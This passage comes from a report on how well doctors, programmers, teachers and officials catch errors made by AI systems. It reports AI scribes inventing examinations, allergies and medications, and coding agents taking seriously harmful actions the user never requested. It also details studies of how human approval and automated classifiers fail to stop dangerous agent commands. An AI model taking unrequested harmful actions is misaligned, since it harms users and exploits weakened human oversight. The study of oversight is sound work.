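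More experienced doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice, a problem that a catch rate doesn't measure. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%.

The lowest figure comes from a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, which Ashoo summarises. Junior clinicians received medical information from GPT-4o during simulated encounters, some of it hallucinated (made up by the model). They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians detected none.

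The clinicians also did no better at catching errors when the clinical stakes were higher. If they had weighed the effort of checking against the possible harm, they should have caught more of the dangerous errors. Perhaps they couldn't tell which errors were dangerous, or simulated harm didn't motivate them.

*Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) tested trainee GPs on a similar task and reported an average accuracy of 55%. This is not directly comparable with the 15.8% catch rate, because accuracy also counts sound answers that were correctly accepted. If half the answers in a test are wrong, someone who approves everything has an accuracy of 50% but a catch rate of zero.

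### What doctors corrected in an emergency department

The doctors in these experiments knew the case only from a screen, but a doctor who checks a discharge document has usually met the patient.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a preprint from October 2026, describes a trial in a children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive discharge documents that either staff assembled from standard templates or a language model drafted on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts. Doctors edited 48 of those drafts before signing.

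| Error in the AI drafts | Number | Corrected by the doctor | Escaped | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 4 | 82% |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 | 16 | 27% |

Both catch rates are uncertain because there were so few errors. A standard calculation that treats the errors as independent gives ranges of 61% to 93% for additions and 13% to 48% for abbreviations. The ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

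Doctors may be careful about unsupported additions but careless about wrongly expanded abbreviations in the same document because additions are easier to notice, though nobody has tested this explanation. An addition puts something new in the document, and a doctor who was there can ask whether it happened. A wrong expansion replaces the doctor's own shorthand with a familiar medical phrase. For example, "LOC" can stand for "level of consciousness" or "loss of consciousness", and a doctor who knows which one they meant may read past the wrong phrase.

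Supporters of user review can cite the 82% catch rate for unsupported additions, and critics can cite the 27% rate for abbreviation errors, but both figures describe the same doctors reading the same drafts. An overall catch rate of 55% would hide this difference, and it would depend on how often the model made each kind of error. If the vendor fixed only the unsupported additions, the overall rate would fall to 27%, even though the doctors were reviewing just as well and patients were safer.

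The researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the doctors' final records as seriously consequential in either group. Twenty known errors still got through in 58 documents, or about one for every three documents. Finding no serious discrepancies in 58 documents is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. At that rate, a department that discharges 50 children a day would have two or three serious discrepancies daily.

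The drafts brought no benefit on the trial's main measure either. Families understood the discharge information about equally well whether their child's document came from the model or the template.

### How often deployed scribes make mistakes

The harm from missed errors also depends on how many errors the drafts contain. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Some were recordings of British GPs with actors as patients, others were American clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the rest. The scribes produced 565 notes, most in August 2026.

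An AI model checked every note for errors twelve times. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each suspected error, and a third settled disagreements. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. The share ranged from 21.3% for one product to 42.3% for another, though the researchers warn against ranking the products because they didn't all receive the consultations in the same form.

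Two of the three scribes wrote up telephone calls as if the doctor had physically examined the patient. In one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, yet the note described the patient's rash under "physical examination". Another patient, who had chest pain, gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies. The note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin, which could keep the patient from getting aspirin during a heart attack. In a third note, the scribe recorded that a patient took nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned, instead of ibuprofen for cramps.

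The clinicians in these consultations could have caught all three errors from memory. Whether they would have is unknown, because nobody had to sign the notes. Fox and colleagues say they didn't measure what clinicians catch when they sign notes.

The scribes also had no patient record to work from. A product built into the record system would usually have the patient's name, sex and appointment date, so it wouldn't have to infer them from the audio. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

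The count depends even more on how strict the reviewer is. For about a fifth of the notes, Fox and colleagues compared several standards of review:

| Standard of review | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|
| Full panel of AI models, told to refute a finding if at all defensible | 27.8% |
| The gentler of the panel's two main models alone, with the same strict instruction | 54.8% |
| The harsher model alone, told to keep whatever a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 96.5% |

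Two clinicians, one of them independent of the study, also reviewed 13 candidate errors that the panel had rated as important but refused to count, and they considered all 13 genuine. The 31.3% figure is therefore probably low by the standards of a working doctor, who might want to change something in almost every note.

The definition of an error also affects catch rates. The strict panel verified 134 findings in that fifth of the notes, and the lenient review verified 1,023, including all 134. Suppose doctors had corrected 100 of the 134 and nothing else. Their catch rate would be 75% by the strict standard and 10% by the lenient one. A hospital's reported catch rate is therefore of little use unless the hospital also states what it counted as an error.

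### Errors that doctors reported themselves

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked doctors to judge AI-drafted notes on patients they had seen themselves. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them.

Reported errors included omissions in 18% of the rated drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and material the scribe had included or attributed by mistake in 9.3%. Nineteen drafts, or 5.3%, contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One included an instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which wasn't the doctor's plan. Another wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes.

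If the same 5.3% applied to all 7,545 notes, about 400 drafts would have contained a potentially serious error. This is a rough estimate, because the doctors who rated the notes were volunteers and most rated fewer than the 20 notes they had been asked to rate.

The doctors could report only the errors they noticed. They gave half of the ratings within about four hours of the visit, when memories were fresh, but the researchers didn't check the ratings against recordings. The survey therefore leaves out errors that doctors overlooked when signing a note. The true error rate may be higher than the doctors reported, and nobody can use their reports to calculate what share of errors they caught.

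Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison in which the error burden of the same set of AI notes was 24.4% according to an automated reviewer and 6.2% according to unaided clinicians. Clinicians may have missed about three-quarters of the problems, or the automated reviewer may have counted many things that clinicians consider harmless. Both probably happened, but the two figures don't show how much each contributed to the gap.

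In *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,003 British GPs in August 2025, of whom 141 used an AI scribe. Among these users, 44% found errors in 10% to 30% of their notes. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant, but 14% considered them significant to critical.

More than a third of users said errors were more common when several people were in the room or when the patient had a complex medical history. Nearly a third said the same about patients whose first language wasn't English. Doctors may also find these visits hard to remember accurately, so the draft and the doctor's memory could be least reliable for the same visits.

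In the survey, 41% of users said they corrected nearly all of their notes, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. The second group may have simpler consultations, tolerate small mistakes, or read less carefully. Self-reported correction rates can't show which explanation is right. The survey also overrepresents GPs who are comfortable with technology, because the researchers recruited through an online network.

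### Errors that patients found

Some errors get past the doctor and come to light only when a patient reads the letter. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, warned about this in August 2026. One patient's test result was "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The AI scribe left out "null", and the patient was wrongly told that they had the damage.

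Another scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, although the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it. A third left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

Healthwatch's examples are valuable because they are errors from real care that clinicians missed, but they can't be used to estimate an error rate. The number of notes produced by the 27 scribes in use in England is unknown, as is the share of patients who read theirs. Healthwatch also hears mainly about mistakes that patients can recognise. For example, a patient who has never taken Prozac will notice it in a letter, but one who reads that they have demyelination can't know that the test found none.

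### Why edit counts are a poor measure

Hospitals often have data on how much of each draft doctors change, which looks like a measure of review. At UC Davis, the scribe's vendor calculated that doctors changed 9.0% of the words in the median note, with averages for individual doctors ranging from 1.9% to 69.3%. Doctors left 14.9% of notes unchanged. Studies of AI-drafted replies to patients commonly use similar measures, according to Guo and colleagues' review of secure messaging.

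Clinicians may edit an AI draft without correcting an error. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the AI drafts and finished versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. They divided the changes into 713 units, each of which could involve several topics.

| Topic of the edit | Share of edits |
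|---|---|
| Procedures, tests and lab orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Swapping medical terms and plain language | 7.2% |
| Politeness and rapport | 3.1% |

The clinicians mostly edited the medical substance of the notes rather than the wording, but many substantive edits don't fix an error. Changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy" makes a correct draft more specific, while changing a dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra from "one pump" to "500 mg" corrects a mistake. Both edits are a few words long, so counting the changed words barely distinguishes them.

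The researchers also chose only notes that clinicians had edited, so their study provides evidence about what clinicians change, but not about errors that remained in those notes or in notes that clinicians signed without editing.

Editing an AI draft can make it less complete. In a South Korean study described in the urgent care journal JUCM, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes with and without AI drafts. The notes they edited from AI drafts scored higher than the ones they wrote alone, with 4.38 out of 5 for correctness compared with 4.20. But the edited notes scored lower for completeness than the untouched drafts, at 4.23 compared with 4.34. In shortening or rewriting the drafts, the physicians apparently removed some content that the graders wanted.

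An untouched note is just as ambiguous, because it may have needed no changes or the doctor may not have read it. If a hospital's median edit falls from 9% to 4% over a year, the scribe may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped paying attention. Taylor and colleagues suggest watching for such trends to detect changes in vigilance. Such a trend could be a sensible reason to start an audit, but the hospital would need the audit to find out what caused it.

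Doctors can edit drafts often and still miss most errors. In the children's emergency department, they edited 83% of the drafts but left 16 of the 22 wrong abbreviations in place. To measure how many errors doctors catch, someone has to find the errors in the draft and then check whether they remain in the signed version.

### How well the figures apply to ordinary work

Wrong outputs were much more common in the experiments than they would be in most everyday products. The AI was wrong on 12 of the 50 mammograms in the 2023 experiment and 28 of the 60 in the Nottingham study, and half the recommendations given to the treatment group in Pakistan contained an error. If people grow more suspicious as they see mistakes, doctors would catch a smaller share of errors in normal use than they did in these tests.

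Other features of the experiments could have made catch rates lower than they would be in ordinary work. Participants had no patient in front of them and no memory of a visit, and their mistakes would harm nobody. The radiologists in the 2023 study weren't using a real AI product. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study, who did use a working model, could partly distinguish good advice from bad. Nobody knows whether these differences from ordinary work cancel out, so it would be unwise to apply the 15.8% or the 45.5% directly to a doctor signing notes.

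The models are also old. GPT-4o generated both the advice in Pakistan and the hallucinations that junior clinicians missed, and the doctors at UC Davis were using a scribe from the summer of 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. The commercial scribes that Fox and colleagues tested in mid-2026 still made serious errors, inventing examinations and allergies.

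Doctors make mistakes without AI too. *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a study at Imperial College London in which researchers gathered 1,294 real hospital stays and used GPT-4o-mini to write the discharge summaries for half of them. Twelve doctors who didn't know which summaries were AI-written would have approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of those written by clinicians. But approval depends on doctors noticing errors. If fluent writing makes errors harder to notice, some of the 22-point advantage may come from errors that the twelve doctors missed.

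Other comparisons favour people. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which raters scored notes by eleven AI scribes below notes by 18 human note-takers on every aspect of quality. They also cite a vendor's own study that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes. The evidence is mixed, so a hospital can't assume its AI drafts are better or worse than what its doctors would have written.

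### What a field study would have to measure

Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) argue in *From authoring to editing* that relying on a doctor's review of AI notes requires that the doctor be competent at reviewing them and actually do the review. They wrote in October 2026 that there was no published evidence on either condition. The emergency department trial appeared later that month, and its two catch rates provide some initial evidence, but they cover 44 errors in one department.

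A study that settled the catch rate for scribes would need to work roughly as follows:

1. A hospital keeps the recording, the AI draft and the signed note for a random sample of ordinary visits. The sample includes doctors who didn't volunteer to try the scribe and who have used it for several months.
2. Reviewers who haven't seen the signed note compare the draft with the recording and list the errors by type and severity.
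3. Other reviewers check which errors the doctor corrected, which remained, and which new ones the doctor introduced.
4. The hospital randomly assigns some visits to be written up without AI, and reviewers examine those notes in the same way, so that reviewed drafts can be compared with notes that doctors write alone.

Because serious errors are rare, the sample would have to be large. To estimate a catch rate near 50% to within about 10 percentage points, researchers need roughly 96 serious errors. If 5.3% of drafts contain one, as doctors at UC Davis reported, they would have to review about 1,800 notes. If a better model makes serious errors in only 1% of drafts, they would need about 9,600. Estimating the rate separately for omissions, wrong doses and invented findings would require several times as many notes.

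AI models could do much of the searching, as they did for Fox and colleagues, but the count would omit any error the models missed. People would have to search some notes independently to find out how often that happens, and they wouldn't always agree on what they found. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were genuine. Their agreement was just 0.24, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Publishing the catch rate under both a strict and a lenient standard would at least show the effect of that disagreement.

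Some errors would still go undetected, such as the omission of something the doctor saw but didn't say aloud. Hospitals that delete audio after a week, like the one in Amsterdam, would also have to get patients' consent and arrange longer storage before the study began.

Raka and colleagues propose an easier alternative, which is to insert known mistakes into AI notes from simulated visits, have trainees correct them, and record the detection rate for each type of error. Because the researchers planted the errors, there is no dispute about how many there were. But trainees in a simulation centre expect a test, so they may check the notes more carefully than a doctor would at the end of a long clinic.

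The study would also have to run long enough to detect any decline in the catch rate. In one comparison that Sánchez reviews, doctors doing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted an AI tool, and in 22.4% after they had used it routinely. This before-and-after comparison can't prove that the tool caused the drop, but it is a reason not to assume that the catch rate from a scribe's first month will last.

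Comparing clinics would be more useful than reporting a single average. If doctors with the transcript and protected reading time caught 80% of serious errors and doctors without them caught 30%, hospitals would have good evidence for paying for both. If both groups caught about 30%, hospitals should probably spend the money on making the drafts more accurate instead.

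## What programmers and public officials catch and miss

Programmers can run code as often as they like to see whether it works, which gives them an advantage over doctors who review AI-drafted notes. Yet in a controlled test, programmers missed most of the defects that automatic checks didn't expose. In everyday use, people approve almost every action a coding agent requests. There is less evidence about public officials, and much of it comes from people who do comparable work, such as recruiters, teachers and army cadets.

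### Silent defects in code

The 36 programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, a catch rate of 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues gave each programmer six tasks in two rounds. In each round, the coding agent produced one correct solution, one with a silent defect, and one that failed the compulsory checks and came with a comment explaining why. The researchers warned participants at the start that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done.

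| Stage reached | First round (36 attempts) | Second round (35 attempts) | Total (71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked a relevant risk | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 | 28 |

The last row includes two defects, one in each round, that participants fixed by a less targeted route.

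The catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, although participants were no more likely to do extra checking. Their checks more often produced evidence of the defect, and they more often understood it. Seeing their first results may have taught them what to look for, but practice could also explain the improvement.

One participant said failing a task had made them suspect a trap. People at work don't usually expect planted defects, so the first-round figure may be closer to ordinary practice. But another participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more if the stakes were high.

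Some defects were also much harder to catch than others. Nine of 12 participants noticed that the code ignored refunds, and anyone who knows what a refund is can think of a suitable test. Only one of 12 caught a fault in a scheduling task. The code was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but it also merged back-to-back classes because the agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". To expose this, a participant had to think of testing two classes where one starts exactly when the other ends.

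Participants' confidence hardly reflected these differences. It averaged 4.5 out of 5 for the refund task and 4.1 for the scheduling task. Participants were usually confident even when they missed a defect, and their average confidence barely fell after they saw their first-round results. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 when they caught the defect and 3.5 when they missed it.

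More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six people were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect, so an employer can't assume that someone who regularly delegates work to agents is good at finding the agents' mistakes.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed the defect (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that measured review by counting clicks and keystrokes would not count that time.

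A visible failure may have made participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task that had failed the checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct solution came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this only suggestive because just six people did the tasks in the second order. If the effect is real, it offers little protection with a good model, since few silent defects will directly follow a visible failure.

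### Approving what an agent does

Coding agents also run commands, read files and install software, and many ask the user's permission first. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so someone who reviews only the code won't find the damage.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. This suggests that knowing about the risks isn't enough to make developers careful. It doesn't show that knowing makes them less careful, because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and tire of more approval requests.

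Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) by Anthropic, which develops both the agent and the language models behind it. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that review is bad. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands.

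Anthropic used planted errors to find out how many dangerous commands people stop. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with those of its "auto mode", in which an automated classifier decides which actions to block. It published the totals, from which the full breakdown follows:

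| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Using both would have stopped only six (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, so human review added very little protection in this test.

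Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when they met it early in a session, and about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more other requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so the comparison is between different people, and those with long sessions may have differed in other ways. But the decline fits what Bainbridge and later psychologists expected of people who watch for rare faults.

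Anthropic used these results to justify a commercial decision: since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not destroy anything of their own, so real users might be more careful.

The company's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model made these judgements, and users who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

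Gomes and McPeak, writing for the competing coding tool Cursor in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, also say that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts. Both companies sell products that work better with fewer interruptions, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but Wu and colleagues' survey points the same way.

### From approving to interrupting

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes what the agent would do, so users can compare it with what they want. To judge a single command, they have to know what it does and how it fits into work they may not have followed. Some rejected plans were probably sound, since users may have preferred another approach. Still, people seem to engage more when they understand what they are reviewing.

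For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants mostly understood an agent through visible effects such as its output and changes to files, and were less sure what it did out of sight. How closely they scrutinised requests depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. The researchers warn vendors not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since users may just be tired of answering.

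Asking users to write rules in advance may not solve this problem. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants' own rules blocked fewer of the actions that overstepped the agent's task than asking them to approve each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer.

As users gain experience, they tend to step in when something looks wrong instead of approving each step. Resilient Cyber reports that new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reposted by the Greek Courier, reports that new users interrupt the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of the agent's work.

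Interrupting an agent may be better oversight than clicking "approve", since a person who interrupts has usually noticed something. But an interruption can come too late to undo a deletion, and users may interrupt because they changed their minds rather than to correct the agent. Nobody has shown that experienced users catch a larger share of errors. Some of the shift may also come from users turning off a default they disliked, since Claude Code at the time asked for approval of every action unless told otherwise.

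### Recommendations that discriminate

Public officials more often review recommendations about people than commands or code. In the experiment that the EDPS cites as a warning about management priorities, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this kind of review on 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants chose between applicants with an AI's advice, as staff in many public agencies do, though they were not officials themselves.

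In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked each professional to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. Some had no AI advice. Others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave each characteristic.

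The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI, they discriminated against women. A warning and a full display of the AI's preferences did not stop its bias from affecting their choices.

Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so blind trust doesn't explain this result. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice, even when it would help, as algorithm aversion. Participants often overrode the AI, partly to suit their own preferences. An agency that measured only how often its staff overrode a tool could mistake these overrides for careful oversight.

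The participants also had a financial reason to accept the bias. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed earlier in the experiment, and the generic AI predicted performance more accurately on the researchers' data. In follow-up interviews, professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on whether their decisions were right.

EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the experiment for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. The results support that conclusion for people working under these conditions, but they don't show what would have happened if the employer had told staff to correct the bias and rewarded them for it.

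### The same mark with a different label

A reviewer may also treat an error differently depending on who seems to have made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to mark a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. About half believed a colleague had given that mark, and the rest believed an AI had. The researchers had actually chosen it, and it was always wrong, because the work deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark.

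| Average distance from the fair mark | Teachers told a colleague gave the 5 | Teachers told an AI gave the 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (work deserved 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too generous (work deserved 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

When a mark was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought the mark came from an AI. The average difference was 0.2 points, or about 14%. Goulas and colleagues estimated it at 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjusting for the teachers' subjects, locations and other characteristics. When the mark was too generous, labeling it as an AI's had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that teachers may take harshness as a sign of competence, but this explanation is tentative because teachers answered questions about the grader's competence only after giving their own marks.

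The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain. Schools might expect these teachers to supervise AI best.

A teacher who left the mark at 5 would have been 3 points off. Even the group that did best removed only about half of that error, although it was clear from the list. Most of the error had nothing to do with AI, because teachers also stayed too close to a colleague's mark, so telling them to be suspicious of AI would not fix it.

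### Officials and cadets who resisted bad advice

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better, and Green cites them as a counterexample to his own argument. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which reports to investigate, with the help of an algorithm's risk score. A technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues compared what staff did with correct and incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

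These officials had information besides the score, including what the caller had told them. The hiring and banking professionals saw only the characteristics that the generic AI had used, so they had no other facts with which to challenge its output. But extra information doesn't guarantee a good review, since the Greek teachers had a list of the correct answers and still left much of the error uncorrected. The child-welfare tool also produced only a number, and a persuasive written argument might have been harder to resist.

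*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that training and skill may help too. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by looking at its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

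In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Participants had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, so they had something to compare it with.

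The comparison can't establish that military training caused the gap in following wrong advice. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar. The cadets also knew more about AI and were better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of aircraft during practice, compared with 52% for the public. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but other differences between the cadets and the public could explain it.

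Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, according to the study, but this figure is probably too high. The number of trials in the analysis is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the analysis may include trials in which people had nothing to change because their first answer already agreed with the AI.

It is less clear how much extra time would help. The programmers took longer when they found a defect, and Salerno and colleagues' participants said that time pressure affected their scrutiny, but neither study compared reviewers who were given different amounts of time. The cadets resisted most wrong advice after only a few seconds with each aircraft, because the task was simple and they knew which three features to look for. Extra time may not help a programmer much if they don't know what could be wrong with the code.

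The cadets also considered how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they learned that it had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when they learned that it was still being tested. The public changed theirs about equally often either way. Telling reviewers how reliable a system is can therefore help them decide when to trust it, provided they know how to use the information.

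## How much vendors tell users about embedded AI features

The West Point cadets knew how much testing their adviser had gone through, but professionals who use embedded AI features often know less. They may not know that AI produced the text in front of them, which model and instructions produced it, what information it was based on, or whether the feature has changed since they last used it.

### Four things a user may not know

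A reviewer who doesn't know AI was involved has no reason to look for the kinds of mistakes AI makes. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance case, a lawyer used Google's Gemini and two AI tools sold to lawyers, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, to outline a brief in 2025. The lawyer sent the outline to colleagues at another firm, who worked it into the brief without knowing it was made with AI. The special master found that about nine of the brief's 27 legal citations were wrong and that at least two of the cited authorities didn't exist. Doctors face the same problem when they read a note that a colleague wrote with an AI scribe. The disclosure line that NHS England suggests for letters would at least alert them.

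Users may know that AI wrote a draft but not what instructions it was given. The clinicians at the Dutch hospital, for example, couldn't see the prompts for their drafted replies. At Dartmouth, better prompts made drafts much more likely to ask about symptoms. A clinician who can't see the prompt may notice that drafts never ask about pregnancy, but can't tell whether the instructions left the question out or the model failed to follow them.

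Users may also not know what an output is based on. Epic's sepsis model estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined the model's scores for about 77,000 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model ranked patients with sepsis above other patients 87% of the time when predictions from the whole stay were counted. That fell to 53%, barely better than chance, when only predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture were counted. The researchers suspected that the scores partly reflected doctors' own concerns about sepsis, through the tests and treatments they had ordered. A doctor who didn't know this could mistake a high score for independent confirmation.

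With AI scribes, the missing evidence is usually a record of the conversation. Kuhn explains that some products store a recording while others process the sound as it arrives, which may leave the doctor with nothing to replay. Vendors and health systems may also keep recordings or transcripts outside the clinical record. In a lawsuit, a court could compare the doctor's note with a transcript the doctor didn't have when signing the note.

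Finally, a feature can change without the user knowing. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. According to the company's account that September, one bug sent requests to servers set up for a different purpose. About 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Anthropic hadn't replaced the model, and its routine evaluations didn't detect the problem users were reporting. A programmer who had learned in July how much checking Claude Code needed would have been relying on outdated experience in August.

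A new default can also leave users with outdated assumptions about a feature. When auto mode became the default in Claude Code, Anthropic announced the change, but a user who missed the announcement could still have assumed that the agent would ask before running a command.

### What useful documentation would contain

Documentation helps someone catch errors only if it changes what they do. A warning that AI can make mistakes applies equally to every draft, so it doesn't tell a doctor where to look. More specific information about a scribe might look like this:

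| Information | Example | What someone could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The vendor hasn't tested visits with an interpreter | The doctor turns the scribe off for those visits |
| Error rates by type of case | Twice as many errors when three people are in the room | The doctor reads those drafts more slowly |
| Known failures | Drafts describe phone calls as if the doctor had examined the patient | The doctor checks the examination section after every call |
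| Version history | Since March, drafts contain fewer invented findings but leave out more | The doctor looks for gaps, and the hospital repeats its audit |
| Local test results | The scribe misses one medication change in ten at the kidney clinic | The clinic delays adoption or asks a pharmacist to check |

These examples are hypothetical, except for the phone calls, which Fox and colleagues found in two commercial scribes.

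An average error rate wouldn't be enough, because an AI scribe could reach its advertised accuracy overall and still serve some patients badly. Kuhn cites research on home health visits in which speech recognition was less accurate for Black patients than for white patients.

Users and buyers also need to know exactly what a model predicts. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) describes a care management algorithm that underestimated the health needs of Black patients because it relied on predicted costs. A buyer who knew the algorithm relied on predicted costs could have asked whether equally ill patients had received equally expensive care in the past.

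Vendors differ in how much they tell users about embedded AI features. Anthropic published the share of dangerous commands that auto mode's classifier missed in testing, and said which changes people should still review themselves. Programmers can use both to decide when to turn auto mode off. GitHub warns in its documentation that Copilot, its coding assistant, may produce inaccurate or insecure code, and tells users to review and test it. This advice is sound but doesn't help programmers decide which tasks need the most attention. LexisNexis once advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations in its legal research tool, which gave lawyers a reason to check less.

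### When a hospital tested the vendor's figures

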